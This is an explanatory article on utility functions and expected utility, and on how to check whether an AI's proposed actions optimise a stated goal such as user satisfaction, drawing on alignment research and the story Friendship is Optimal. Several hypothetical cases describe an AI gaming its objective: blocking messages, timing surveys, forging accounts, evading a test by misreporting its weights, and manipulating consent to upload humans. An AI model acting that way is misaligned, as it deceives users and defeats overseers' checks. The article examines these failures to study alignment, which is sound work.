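# Judging an AI's actions by its stated utility function, and the problem of optimising human satisfaction

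## What a utility function is and when an action counts as optimal

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank better. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) should choose given its goals and beliefs. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers and investors, and some AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should aim for. An AI designed this way scores the possible results of each option and picks the option with the highest expected score. If the AI or its developer states the function, other people can redo the calculation and check whether a proposed action is the best one by that standard. An obvious goal is to maximise human satisfaction, but satisfaction is hard to define and measure, and even harder to maximise sensibly when the machine's own actions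 change what people want.

### Outcomes, probabilities and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic concepts with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. An outcome is a result she cares about for its own sake. Here the possible outcomes are being dry but carrying an umbrella, being wet, and being dry with her hands free. A preference compares two options. She either prefers one or is indifferent, which means she ranks them equally. She does not control the weather, so she also needs a probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely rain is. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.6 and has the utilities in this table.

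| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × u(o)

Here A is an action, o is an outcome, P(o if A) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, u(o) is the outcome's utility, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather, so its expected utility is also 5. The rule is to choose an action with the highest expected utility, so she takes the umbrella. If two actions tie for the highest expected utility, either is optimal.

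Her ranking of the outcomes is not enough to settle this. If the utilities were 8 for hands free, 4 for encumbered and 2 for wet, the order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it 4, so the advice would reverse. A scale that records only order, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness (topaz ranks above talc because it scratches talc), therefore cannot be used to weigh risks. The numbers must also record how far apart the outcomes are, and it is not obvious how anyone would determine those distances.

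### Reading a utility off a gamble

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived utilities from preferences over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. In its example, you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, so Cardiff is given a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. You then choose between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble that sends you to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise. You take Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is tiny and the gamble when Cardiff is nearly certain. At some probability in between, you are indifferent.

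Suppose you are indifferent between Bangkok and the gamble when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. The gamble's expected utility is (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. If you were instead indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was 1/10, Bangkok's utility would be 0.1, making it only slightly better than Amsterdam. You can find the utility of any other destination ranked between Amsterdam and Cardiff in the same way.

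The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We could instead have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok, three quarters of the way up, would then get 4. Each new utility is the old one multiplied by 4, plus 1. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change any choice between gambles, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather.

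This is why "twice as satisfied" has no meaning on a utility scale. In the umbrella table, walking with free hands has a utility of 10, twice the 5 for carrying the umbrella. If we add 10 to every utility, the outcomes score 20, 15 and 10, and free hands are only a third better than the umbrella. The walker's preferences haven't changed, and she still takes the umbrella, because taking it now has an expected utility of 15 and leaving it 14. Whether an AI has doubled somebody's utility therefore depends on where the zero was put. The ratio between differences, however, stays the same when the scale changes. On both holiday scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

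### The four axioms and the theorem

The holiday exercise assumed that a break-even gamble exists and that you judge gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that these assumptions hold exactly when an agent's preferences over outcomes, and over gambles between them, satisfy four conditions, known as axioms.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that can't compare two options violates this requirement. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C, so its preferences can't be circular.

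Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. So however terrible an outcome is, the agent would accept some gamble that includes it, if its probability is small enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that many people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars would cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

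Independence is the least intuitive of the four. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an example. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and you can flip one of two coins with the same weighting. On heads, the first coin wins you an apple and the second wins you a banana. On tails, both win you chocolate. Independence requires you to prefer the first coin, whatever the weighting, because the chocolate is the same for both and should make no difference.

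The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. People do break the axioms, and philosophers dispute whether reason requires anyone to obey them, but the theorem itself is undisputed mathematics.

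Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and derived utilities from them. They did not show that agents have a quantity of utility inside them that they try to increase, and an agent can satisfy the theorem's axioms without calculating anything. They also took the probabilities as known. The statistician Leonard Savage later gave a longer list of axioms from which one can derive both an agent's utilities and its degrees of belief.

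### What "optimal" is relative to

An action is optimal if no available alternative has a higher expected utility, given a utility function and a set of beliefs. Changing the available actions, the utility function or the beliefs can change which action is optimal.

Whether an action is optimal depends on the agent's beliefs and the available alternatives, as well as on her utility function. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If she thinks the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 110 and is optimal. If she lowers that chance to 40%, the expected utility falls to 92 and staying at home becomes optimal, though what she wants hasn't changed. (The tipping point is about 44%.)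 If she chooses the boat at 50% and it leaks, her choice was still optimal given her beliefs. But if a friend had also offered her a boat that was certain to be seaworthy, the first boat would not have been optimal, even though its expected utility would still have been 110.

The utility function can matter just as much. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines an AI police officer that sees a hitman aim at a victim and must decide whether to shoot. He assigns each combination of fates a utility, from 0 if both men die to 1 if both are unhurt. The victim's fate counts four times as much as the hitman's, so "hitman dead, victim unhurt" gets 0.8 and the reverse gets 0.2. If the AI shoots, it expects a 70% chance that the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, with the remaining 30% spread over other combinations. If it holds fire, it expects the victim to die with probability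 0.7, be wounded with probability 0.2 and escape with probability 0.1. The expected utility is 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for holding fire, so the AI shoots.

If the probabilities stay the same but the two men are weighted equally, the expected utility of shooting drops to about 0.55, that of holding fire rises to 0.60, and the optimal action is to let the hitman fire. Most people would find that result appalling, but the arithmetic is correct. An action is optimal according to a given utility function, so anyone who objects to the result has to object to the function, the probabilities or the list of options.

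### Choices, goals, rewards and welfare

Writers use the word "utility" for several different things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Many economists and decision theorists treat a utility function as only a convenient way to represent an agent's preferences, a view Thoma calls "constructivist". On this view, an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities. The strictest version also takes a preference to be just a choice or a disposition to choose. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which means people can choose against their own preferences.

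It can be easy to construct a utility function that an agent maximises. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that, for any fixed rule that picks one action in each situation, one can define a score of +1 whenever the agent follows the rule and −1 whenever it does not. An agent that follows the rule then maximises that score by construction. So the claim that a system behaves as if it maximised some function is almost uninformative unless one also specifies which function, and why that one.

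Hibbard's AI police officer uses its table of utilities to choose what to do. It predicts the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds the results and picks the action with the largest total. Changing an entry in the table may therefore change how the AI acts, whereas editing the utility function that an economist has fitted to a shopper's receipts can't change how she behaves.

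Reward is a separate concept from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. It is a number the system receives at each step, and the system learns to accumulate as much of it as it can. When DeepMind trained a system to play Atari games, the reward was the game score. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it holds.

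The difficulty is that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can attach to a whole history, everything the agent observes and does from start to finish, whereas a reward usually depends only on the latest step. Suppose a household robot should serve exactly one cup of coffee. The first cup is good and the second is bad, but the act of serving looks the same both times, so a reward that depends on that act alone cannot tell them apart (unless the robot's observations include a tally of cups). One could always pay the robot the change in the utility of its history so far, but then the reward depends on the entire past. Bowling and colleagues proved that a step-by-step reward can stand in for the utility of histories only if preferences obey a fifth axiom on top of the original four. With it, utility takes the form

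u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is a single step, h is the history that follows, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the gap in utility between them by that factor but may never reverse it. The coffee goal fails the test, since serving a cup reverses the ranking of "one more cup" and "no more cups". *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* reaches a similar conclusion from a somewhat different set of axioms.

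The preferences that a utility function describes usually belong to the developer, and the machine does the maximising. A reward function is therefore the developer's attempt to write a goal down, and it can be a poor attempt even when the machine earns the maximum reward.

Finally, utility differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. People confuse the two partly because Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Modern decision theorists usually use it to mean preference, and preferences need not be selfish. A parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die, in which case the outcome where the parent dies and the child lives has the higher utility for the parent. The economist Amartya Sen thought a person needs at least three separate rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that adds sympathy for others, and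 one for commitments that may conflict with both.

The four axioms apply to a single agent and require only that its preferences be consistent with one another, whatever their content. A man who consistently prefers his own ruin to his recovery can therefore satisfy them. By the theorem, he then has a utility function, and his optimal action under it is whichever one is most likely to ruin him. That action need not be good for him or for anyone else. The theorem also provides no common unit for comparing his utilities with another person's.

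## Checking a proposed action against a stated utility function

Suppose a user asks an AI system for its opinion of a business plan. The developer has stated that the system's goal is to maximise the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and the AI proposes to praise the plan. To find out whether praise is the optimal action, a checker has to list the options, fix the beliefs about their outcomes, fix the horizon (how far into the future the score counts), score the outcomes, average the scores for each option and compare the averages. Most disagreements about the verdict come from the inputs rather than the arithmetic, which is easy.

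### A business plan that may be flawed

In this invented example, the AI can praise the user's plan, criticise it, or propose a pilot (a small trial before she invests her savings). The plan is flawed with probability p.

| Option | Score tomorrow | Score after a year if flawed | Score after a year if sound | Expected score after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7p |
| Criticise | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
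| Propose a pilot | 6 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

If only tomorrow counts, praise is optimal whatever p is, because a flaw won't have shown up by then. After a year, praise is worth 2 with probability p and 9 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 9 − 7p. That is higher than the value of criticism only if p is below 1/7 (about 14%), and higher than the value of the pilot only if p is below 1/14 (about 7%). So by the one-year score, praise is the wrong choice unless the AI has very good reason to think the plan is sound.

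At p = 0.1 praise is worth 8.3, which is more than criticism but less than the pilot. If whoever drew up the list of options had overlooked the pilot, the proposal would have passed, and that person may well have relied on the AI for the list. If the AI could find out whether the plan is flawed without losing any utility, say by going through the spreadsheet before it answers, it could praise a sound plan and propose a pilot for a flawed one. That is worth 9(1 − p) + 8.5p = 9 − 0.5p, which is more than either praise or the pilot unless the AI is already certain.

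The checker also needs a value for p. An AI that puts p at 5% scores praise at 8.65 and passes its own proposal. A checker who has seen many businesses fail might put p at 30%, which lowers the score to 6.9. Both calculations are correct. It helps to run the check twice, once with the AI's beliefs and once with the checker's. If the proposal passes only with the AI's beliefs, the results suggest a disagreement about the facts and give no reason to suspect the AI's goal.

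The second run may be impossible if the AI knows far more than the checker. Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience whose AI talks every day with billions of customers and learns a model of how they influence one another. He argues that no human brain could follow such a model, and in his scenario the chief executive gives up and tells the machine to maximise profits. Anyone checking that AI's proposals would have to trust its probabilities and could verify only the multiplication.

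A utility function can count both horizons. Let tomorrow's score have weight w and the year's score weight 1 − w, and let p be 1/2. Praise is then worth 9w + 5.5(1 − w) and the pilot 6w + 8.5(1 − w). These are equal when w is 1/2, so praise scores higher if the developer weights the present slightly more, and the pilot does if the developer weights the future slightly more. "Maximise the user's satisfaction" doesn't specify w, so a developer who states only that goal hasn't settled which action is better.

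The scores are guesses too. The 2 for a flawed plan that the AI praised is right only if the user takes the failure badly. If she took it well and her score were 7, praise would have an expected score of 9 − 2p and would beat the pilot for any p below 1/4. The table also leaves out everyone else with a stake in the plan, such as the user's employees and the bank that lends her the money, and including them could change the answer again.

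People often skip the averaging. At p = 0.1 the plan is probably sound, so someone who scores each option by its likeliest result gives praise a 9 and picks it. But the average for praise is 8.3, which is lower than the pilot's. Someone more anxious might score each option by its worst result, and would then reject praise even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million. Neither method maximises expected utility, though both can be sensible in ordinary life.

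In the final comparison, the size of the gap is worth reporting along with the verdict. Praise falls 0.2 points short of the pilot at p = 0.1 and 3 points short at p = 0.5. A verdict of "fail" alone would not distinguish the two cases, though few users would complain about the first.

### What the words of a goal refer to

The check described so far depends on everyone knowing what the satisfaction score measures. A goal stated in words can refer to facts in the world, the AI's observations, or people's reports, and an action that scores well under one reading can score badly under another.

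Suppose p = 1/2 and the AI can also choose the date of the developer's satisfaction survey and block the user's messages. The developer may have used the same sentence to state any of three goals. If the goal refers to how the user is really doing after a year, the pilot is still the best of the original options. If it refers to her answer in the survey, the AI does better to praise the plan and schedule the survey for tomorrow, when she will answer 9. If it refers to the average tone of the messages that reach the AI, the best course is to praise the plan, wait for her thanks and then block her later messages.

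Hibbard calls failures like message-blocking self-delusion, because the agent improves its observations without changing the world. His remedy is a model-based utility function, which scores the state of the world as the agent infers it from its observations. Blocking messages then doesn't raise the AI's score, because its model of the world still contains an unhappy user. The remedy makes the checker's job harder, because she now has to know which parts of a learned model represent the user and the user's satisfaction. Hibbard also wants the function to specify whose judgement counts and at what date, so that an AI can't raise its score by altering the people who judge.

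The same distinction underlies an old dispute that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) recounts. In 2002, Hibbard proposed that a future superintelligence should maximise human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in 2011 that such a machine might measure happiness by counting the smiling faces it perceived, and would then score highest by filling the universe with tiny smileys. Hibbard and others answered that a system that mistook smileys for happiness could hardly be called intelligent.

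That answer works if the utility function refers to happiness and the AI uses smiles only as evidence of it, because a clever AI would know that a molecular smiley isn't evidence of anyone's happiness. But if the developer mistakenly wrote a function that counts smiles, the smileys are optimal, and more intelligence would help the AI make them faster without correcting the developer's mistake.

Instructions also depend on conditions that the speaker never states. Hibbard points out that most people told to maximise profits would balance this against norms such as not killing and not stealing. An AI with profit as its whole utility function would avoid those acts only to the extent that their legal consequences reduced profits. A human checker is likely to assume these norms without noticing, and may then judge a proposal to be wrong when it is optimal under the function as written.

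### *Friendship is Optimal*

*Friendship is Optimal*, a My Little Pony fan fiction story published in late 2012 by a writer called Iceman, is an unusually thorough fictional treatment of an AI that reasons from a stated goal. Iceman, who later wrote the essay *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), introduced it to readers of the forum LessWrong as a story about an optimizer written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies".

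According to the fan-written TV Tropes page on the story *Friendship is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and Hanna, who runs the studio, builds an AI called Princess Celestia to manage it. Fans call the AI CelestAI. CelestAI concludes that it can satisfy players' values far better if they live inside the game, so it invents a way to copy human minds into it. The copying destroys the body, but CelestAI persuades almost everybody to move in. It then dismantles the Earth for computing material and starts dismantling other galaxies.

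Hanna did build in limits. CelestAI may not coerce anyone into uploading, and it needs a person's consent before it uploads them or alters their mind. These limits have real force, since the last man on Earth refuses to upload and CelestAI has to wait for him to die. But CelestAI follows only their exact wording. Consent means saying the right words, so it can get an executive called Lars drunk before asking him. Coercion has a narrow definition too, and CelestAI is free to arrange a person's circumstances so that uploading becomes the attractive choice. (Whether consent is a good enough condition for changing people is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

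The check applies quite well to the story. CelestAI arranges for Lars to be miserable during his first month in the game so that he will ask it to change his brain to enjoy being a pony, which he does. This is a poor plan if judged over one month, but the game lasts hundreds of millions of years, so one bad month hardly affects the total. The scoring also depends heavily on the programmed definition of "human". One six-limbed species in a distant galaxy meets the definition, so CelestAI invites them to upload. Other intelligent species don't meet it and count for nothing in the utility function, so sparing them would waste resources, and CelestAI turns them into computing material.

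In the same story, a depressed programmer accidentally creates a cruder AI that is about to release a plague to freeze every human face into something like a smile. CelestAI destroys it. That AI pursued an outward sign of happiness, whereas CelestAI understands what people value and gives them a great deal of it. According to TV Tropes, readers sometimes miss the story's warning because the game looks like a utopia. CelestAI's goal is much closer to what people want than a count of smiles is, but CelestAI still destroys most of the universe by following it consistently.

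Iceman chose every event in the story, so it can't be evidence of how a real machine would behave. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post apparently by Iceman on the site that hosts the story, also objects that nothing anyone has built resembles CelestAI. According to the post, neither AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, nor GPT, the language model, has a utility function of the kind discussed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that worked on the theory of agents with such functions. Developers also don't give a system a one-line goal and leave it to extrapolate, according to the post. Heylighen agrees about language models and argues that their goals come from users' prompts.

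The objection is strong against the story as a forecast. It is weaker against the check, because a person can score a proposed action by a stated function however the AI came up with the action. But the checker can't rely on the function to predict what the AI will do in situations she hasn't tested unless the AI really maximises it. If the function is only a description that somebody has attached to the AI, a pass today is weak evidence that later actions will pass, and whether the AI actually acts on the stated function becomes a separate question.

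### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) make the check precise for agents that do maximise something. They set out to design a short set of questions that a person can put to any robot to establish whether its behaviour is acceptable by that person's values. The human's reward function, R, sets the standard, and the robot has its own reward function, R′. The test covers the robot's whole policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in every situation, whereas the business-plan check covered one proposal.

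The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward it can expect from there onwards, with later rewards discounted. Write V\*(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s by the human's reward function, and V(s) for the value of the robot's policy by that same function. The robot is aligned within a margin ε if

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

The margin ε is the largest loss, in the human's own units, that she will accept from any starting point. Exact alignment means ε = 0. If we treat the business plan as a single decision scored after a year, an AI that praises at p = 0.1 loses 0.2 compared with the pilot. That loss is within a margin of 0.5 but not within one of 0.1.

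Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is a rational agent, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function R′. This assumption alone rules out no behaviour, because every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. It is useful because a tester who learns R′ can work out what the robot would do in places where she has never seen it act.

A rational robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human:

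OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

Here OPT means the set of optimal policies under a reward function, and ⊆ means that every policy in the left set is also in the right set. The two reward functions don't have to match. If the human is indifferent between two routes to the shops and the robot strongly prefers the one by the canal, no harm follows. It is dangerous for the robot to be indifferent between options when the human has a preference.

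A simpler test, checking only whether one policy that is optimal for the human is also optimal for the robot, fails when the robot's reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal for the robot, including the human's favourite, so the robot passes the test but may do anything. The same problem arises less obviously when an AI gives praise and the pilot exactly the same score. The pilot is among its optimal actions, but it may still choose praise.

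Brown and colleagues require that, in every state, each action that is optimal for the human have a strictly higher long-run value under R′ than each action that isn't. The all-zero reward fails this test because it gives every action the same value.

A short version of this test assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features of the world. For a robot on a grid, each colour of tile might have its own weight. Each strict comparison then becomes an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. The tester works out the inequalities once from her own reward function, discards the redundant ones, and can use the rest on any robot. In one grid, which represents an island, the human's reward is +50 for the green goal, −1 for each white tile and −50 for the blue water around it. The test then needs only two questions, which check that the robot prefers reaching the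 goal to wandering over more white tiles and prefers white tiles to water.

Four kinds of question allow an exact test on these assumptions.

| What the tester asks the robot for | How many questions she needs |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in particular states | at most k, if there are k features |
| Its long-run values for states and actions | at most k(d + 1), if an action can lead to at most d different states |
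| Which of two courses of events it prefers | a number that grows only logarithmically with the accuracy she wants |

A tester who knows the rewards in k suitably chosen states can solve k equations for the k unknown weights. The tester can also find the weights from long-run values, because the reward in a state equals the value of taking an action there minus the discounted value of the next state. A preference between two courses of events supplies one inequality directly, so the tester never has to learn the weights.

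Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about how the robot chooses. For example, a robot that flips a coin in each state between the right action and a wrong one will choose the right action ten times in a row about once in 1,024 tries. A longer test makes this rarer but not impossible. If the tester could read off the robot's probability for each action in every state of a finite world, she could determine whether it was exactly aligned without assuming it was rational. But that means inspecting the policy itself, and many realistic worlds have too many states for anyone to inspect.

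The proof rules out certainty but allows a good deal of confidence. In simulated grids, tests based on weights or preferences made no errors, and the best of three methods based only on actions was nearly perfect. That method checked actions along routes that are especially informative about the human's reward function.

Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also tried inferring it from preferences between pairs of trajectories in a driving simulation. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. One pilot is limited evidence, but it suggests that the hard part is inferring the human's reward function accurately.

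If a robot moves between environments, a tester who can build any test environment and see the robot's entire policy in it needs only two to establish that the robot is aligned within ε in every environment with the same states and the same human reward function. The proof relies on the fact that a rational robot is aligned within ε in all of these environments if R and R′ differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, where γ is the discount factor.

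A disagreement of at most δ at each step adds up to at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ) over the whole future, which is ε/2 when δ = ε(1 − γ)/2. The robot can therefore overrate its own policy by at most ε/2 and underrate the human's best policy by at most ε/2, so the human loses at most ε. The robot's values have to match the human's more closely as the horizon gets longer. If ε = 1, the two functions may differ by 0.05 per step when γ = 0.9, but by only 0.005 when γ = 0.99.

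Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the human and the robot weigh the same features, and they leave weaker versions of rationality to future work. They also assume that the robot answers accurately. A robot that gave the human's weights when asked for its own would pass the test whatever its real weights were.

### When nobody can compute the maximum

Even if everyone is perfectly honest, someone has to find the best action. Suppose the AI picks one of three replies at each of twenty turns in a conversation. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of replies, without counting variation in what the user says. Brown and colleagues mention a brute-force version of their test, in which the tester computes the robot's optimal policy from its reward weights and then scores that policy by the human's reward function. They reject it as too demanding because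 the tester would have to repeat the work for every robot.

Heylighen thinks slow computers are only part of the problem. Even a shopper with a fixed list of 24 criteria can't say exactly how elegant a product is, or whether sustainability should count three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. In an open environment, the variables also interact, and the number of combinations grows beyond what any physical computer could evaluate. He concludes that a complete utility function for realistic decisions is impossible, and that this rules out the scenario in which a superintelligent AI with almost any goal seeks power as a means to that goal.

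The first conclusion seems right if "complete" means giving a separate, correct score to every possible state of the world. The second doesn't follow as easily. An AI can do damage by strongly optimising an incomplete function, even if it maximises that function only roughly. Heylighen himself treats reward hacking, in which a trained system exploits loopholes in its reward function, as a real problem.

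The checker can show that an action isn't optimal by finding one better alternative, just as the pilot was a better alternative to praise. Showing that an action is optimal is harder, because she has to rule out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. In practice, then, she passes an action when a limited search hasn't found anything better.

One response is to accept an option that is good enough instead of requiring the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". A satisficer sets a threshold, looks through its options and takes one that reaches it. With a threshold of 8 on the year's score and p = 1/2, both criticism (8) and the pilot (8.5) are acceptable, while praise (5.5) is not. Checking a satisficer takes little work, because the checker needs only the score of the chosen action.

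The weakness of a threshold is that it sets no upper limit. Suppose the AI also keeps the user's accounts and could forge them to convince her that the business was thriving, which would put her satisfaction after a year at 9.9. Forgery would also meet the threshold, so the rule gives the AI no reason to avoid it. A satisficer is less likely than a maximiser to search for extreme options, but it may take one that it comes across.

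### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that limits this risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an AI that has the task of winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash, because nobody put crashes into its utility function. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, a set of probabilities for actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as how often human traders take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that part in proportion to the base probabilities. If b(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability is

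Q(a) = b(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

(An action that straddles the cut-off gets only the part of its probability that lies above it.)

Suppose that human advisers faced with the business plan praise it 50% of the time, criticise it 30%, propose a pilot 19%, and forge the accounts 1%. With p = 1/2, the ranking by the year's score is forgery (9.9), the pilot (8.5), criticism (8) and praise (5.5). A maximiser forges the accounts every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps the top 20% of the distribution, which is the 1% for forgery and the 19% for the pilot. It forges with probability 0.01/0.2 = 5% and proposes a pilot the other 95% of the time. Its expected score is 8.57, against about 6.9 for the human advisers.

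The quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. It follows that, for any cost c that is never negative,

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the base distribution

With q = 0.2, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most five times the advisers', and in the forgery example it is exactly five times. The bound holds even for harms the developer forgot to specify, such as market crashes and forged accounts, which is an advantage when such harms are the main worry.

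The guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of the harm under the base distribution, five times at q = 0.2, so it is useful only if disasters are very rare in that distribution. The choice of q also matters. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the advisers, and at q = 0.01 it forges the accounts every time. The guarantee also weakens over long sequences of decisions. If an AI quantilizes ten separate choices, and a disaster requires a particular combination of all ten, the guaranteed limit on its probability is (1/q)¹⁰ times the base rate. With q = 0.2 that factor is nearly ten million.

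Ranking every possible action would take as much computation as finding the maximum. An AI can use a less demanding approximation, which is to draw n actions from the base distribution, score them and take the best. The chance that a particular action is drawn is at most n times its base probability, so the same kind of bound holds with n in place of 1/q.

Checking a quantilizer also differs from checking a maximiser. A quantilizer chooses at random among several actions, so the checker can't judge a single action by whether it is the best one. She can confirm that the action falls within the top fraction q, but safety depends on the base distribution and the value of q, so she should examine those most closely.

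### What a passed check proves

For an AI that maximises the user's satisfaction after a year, forging the accounts is the optimal action of the four. A checker who includes it on the list, agrees with the AI about p and redoes the sums correctly will pass it with a score of 9.9. She will fail the pilot, which nearly everyone would think the better action. She has shown only that nothing else on the list scores higher under that function and those beliefs. She cannot learn from the calculation whether a person's satisfaction is worth maximising when it depends on forged accounts.

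## Whether an AI acts on the values it states

An AI can pass the check on one action without acting on its stated utility function. Suppose the AI in the business-plan example says it maximises the user's satisfaction after a year, but it actually maximises her satisfaction tomorrow. If she hates flattery, praising a doubtful plan would displease her both tomorrow and after a year, so the AI proposes a pilot and passes the check. The next user enjoys flattery, so the AI praises a plan that is probably flawed.

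Hibbard's AI police officer uses a table of utilities that an inspector could read. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain no such table. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them with human feedback. The developers may use a reward function at that stage, but the finished model doesn't look it up when it answers. A language model's account of its values is text it has produced, and only experiments can show whether its choices match that account.

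The experiments use "preference" in the strict sense of a disposition to choose, so the results don't depend on whether a model feels anything.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to recover a utility function from models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many sizes of Llama and Qwen. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

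Models often give different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they sampled about 9,000, concentrating on those whose results were hardest to predict.

They then fitted a random utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own average μ and spread σ. The probability that the AI picks x over y is

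P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and x's average is one point higher, the formula predicts that the AI picks x about 76% of the time. With a three-point lead, it predicts 98%. Fitting means adjusting the averages and spreads until the predictions match the observed shares as closely as possible.

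One can fit such a model to any set of answers, so the test is how well it predicts answers to pairs left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues report in the later conference version that it predicted 92.0% of these answers correctly for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. Accuracy was higher for language models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used as the measure of capability.

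They also tested some of the conditions behind the utility theorem. They tested transitivity by looking for cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. To test expected utility, they had models compare gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, with ordinary outcomes. They then checked whether each gamble's fitted utility equalled the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models.

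They measured completeness by how decisively a model chose. This is a poor measure because completeness allows indifference, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" doesn't show whether a model is indifferent or unable to compare the options.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". As evidence, they report that in larger models, a simple formula could predict an outcome's fitted utility fairly well from the internal activity its description produced. In the smallest model, the formula did little better than chance. The ranking can therefore be recovered from a larger model's internal state, but this doesn't show that the model uses the ranking to choose.

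In a more direct test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and compared each answer with the model's fitted utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing among many paintings, but an agent that maximised the fitted function would do it nearly every time, allowing for some error in the fit. The answers were also only statements about what the model would do.

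### Disputes over the fitted utilities

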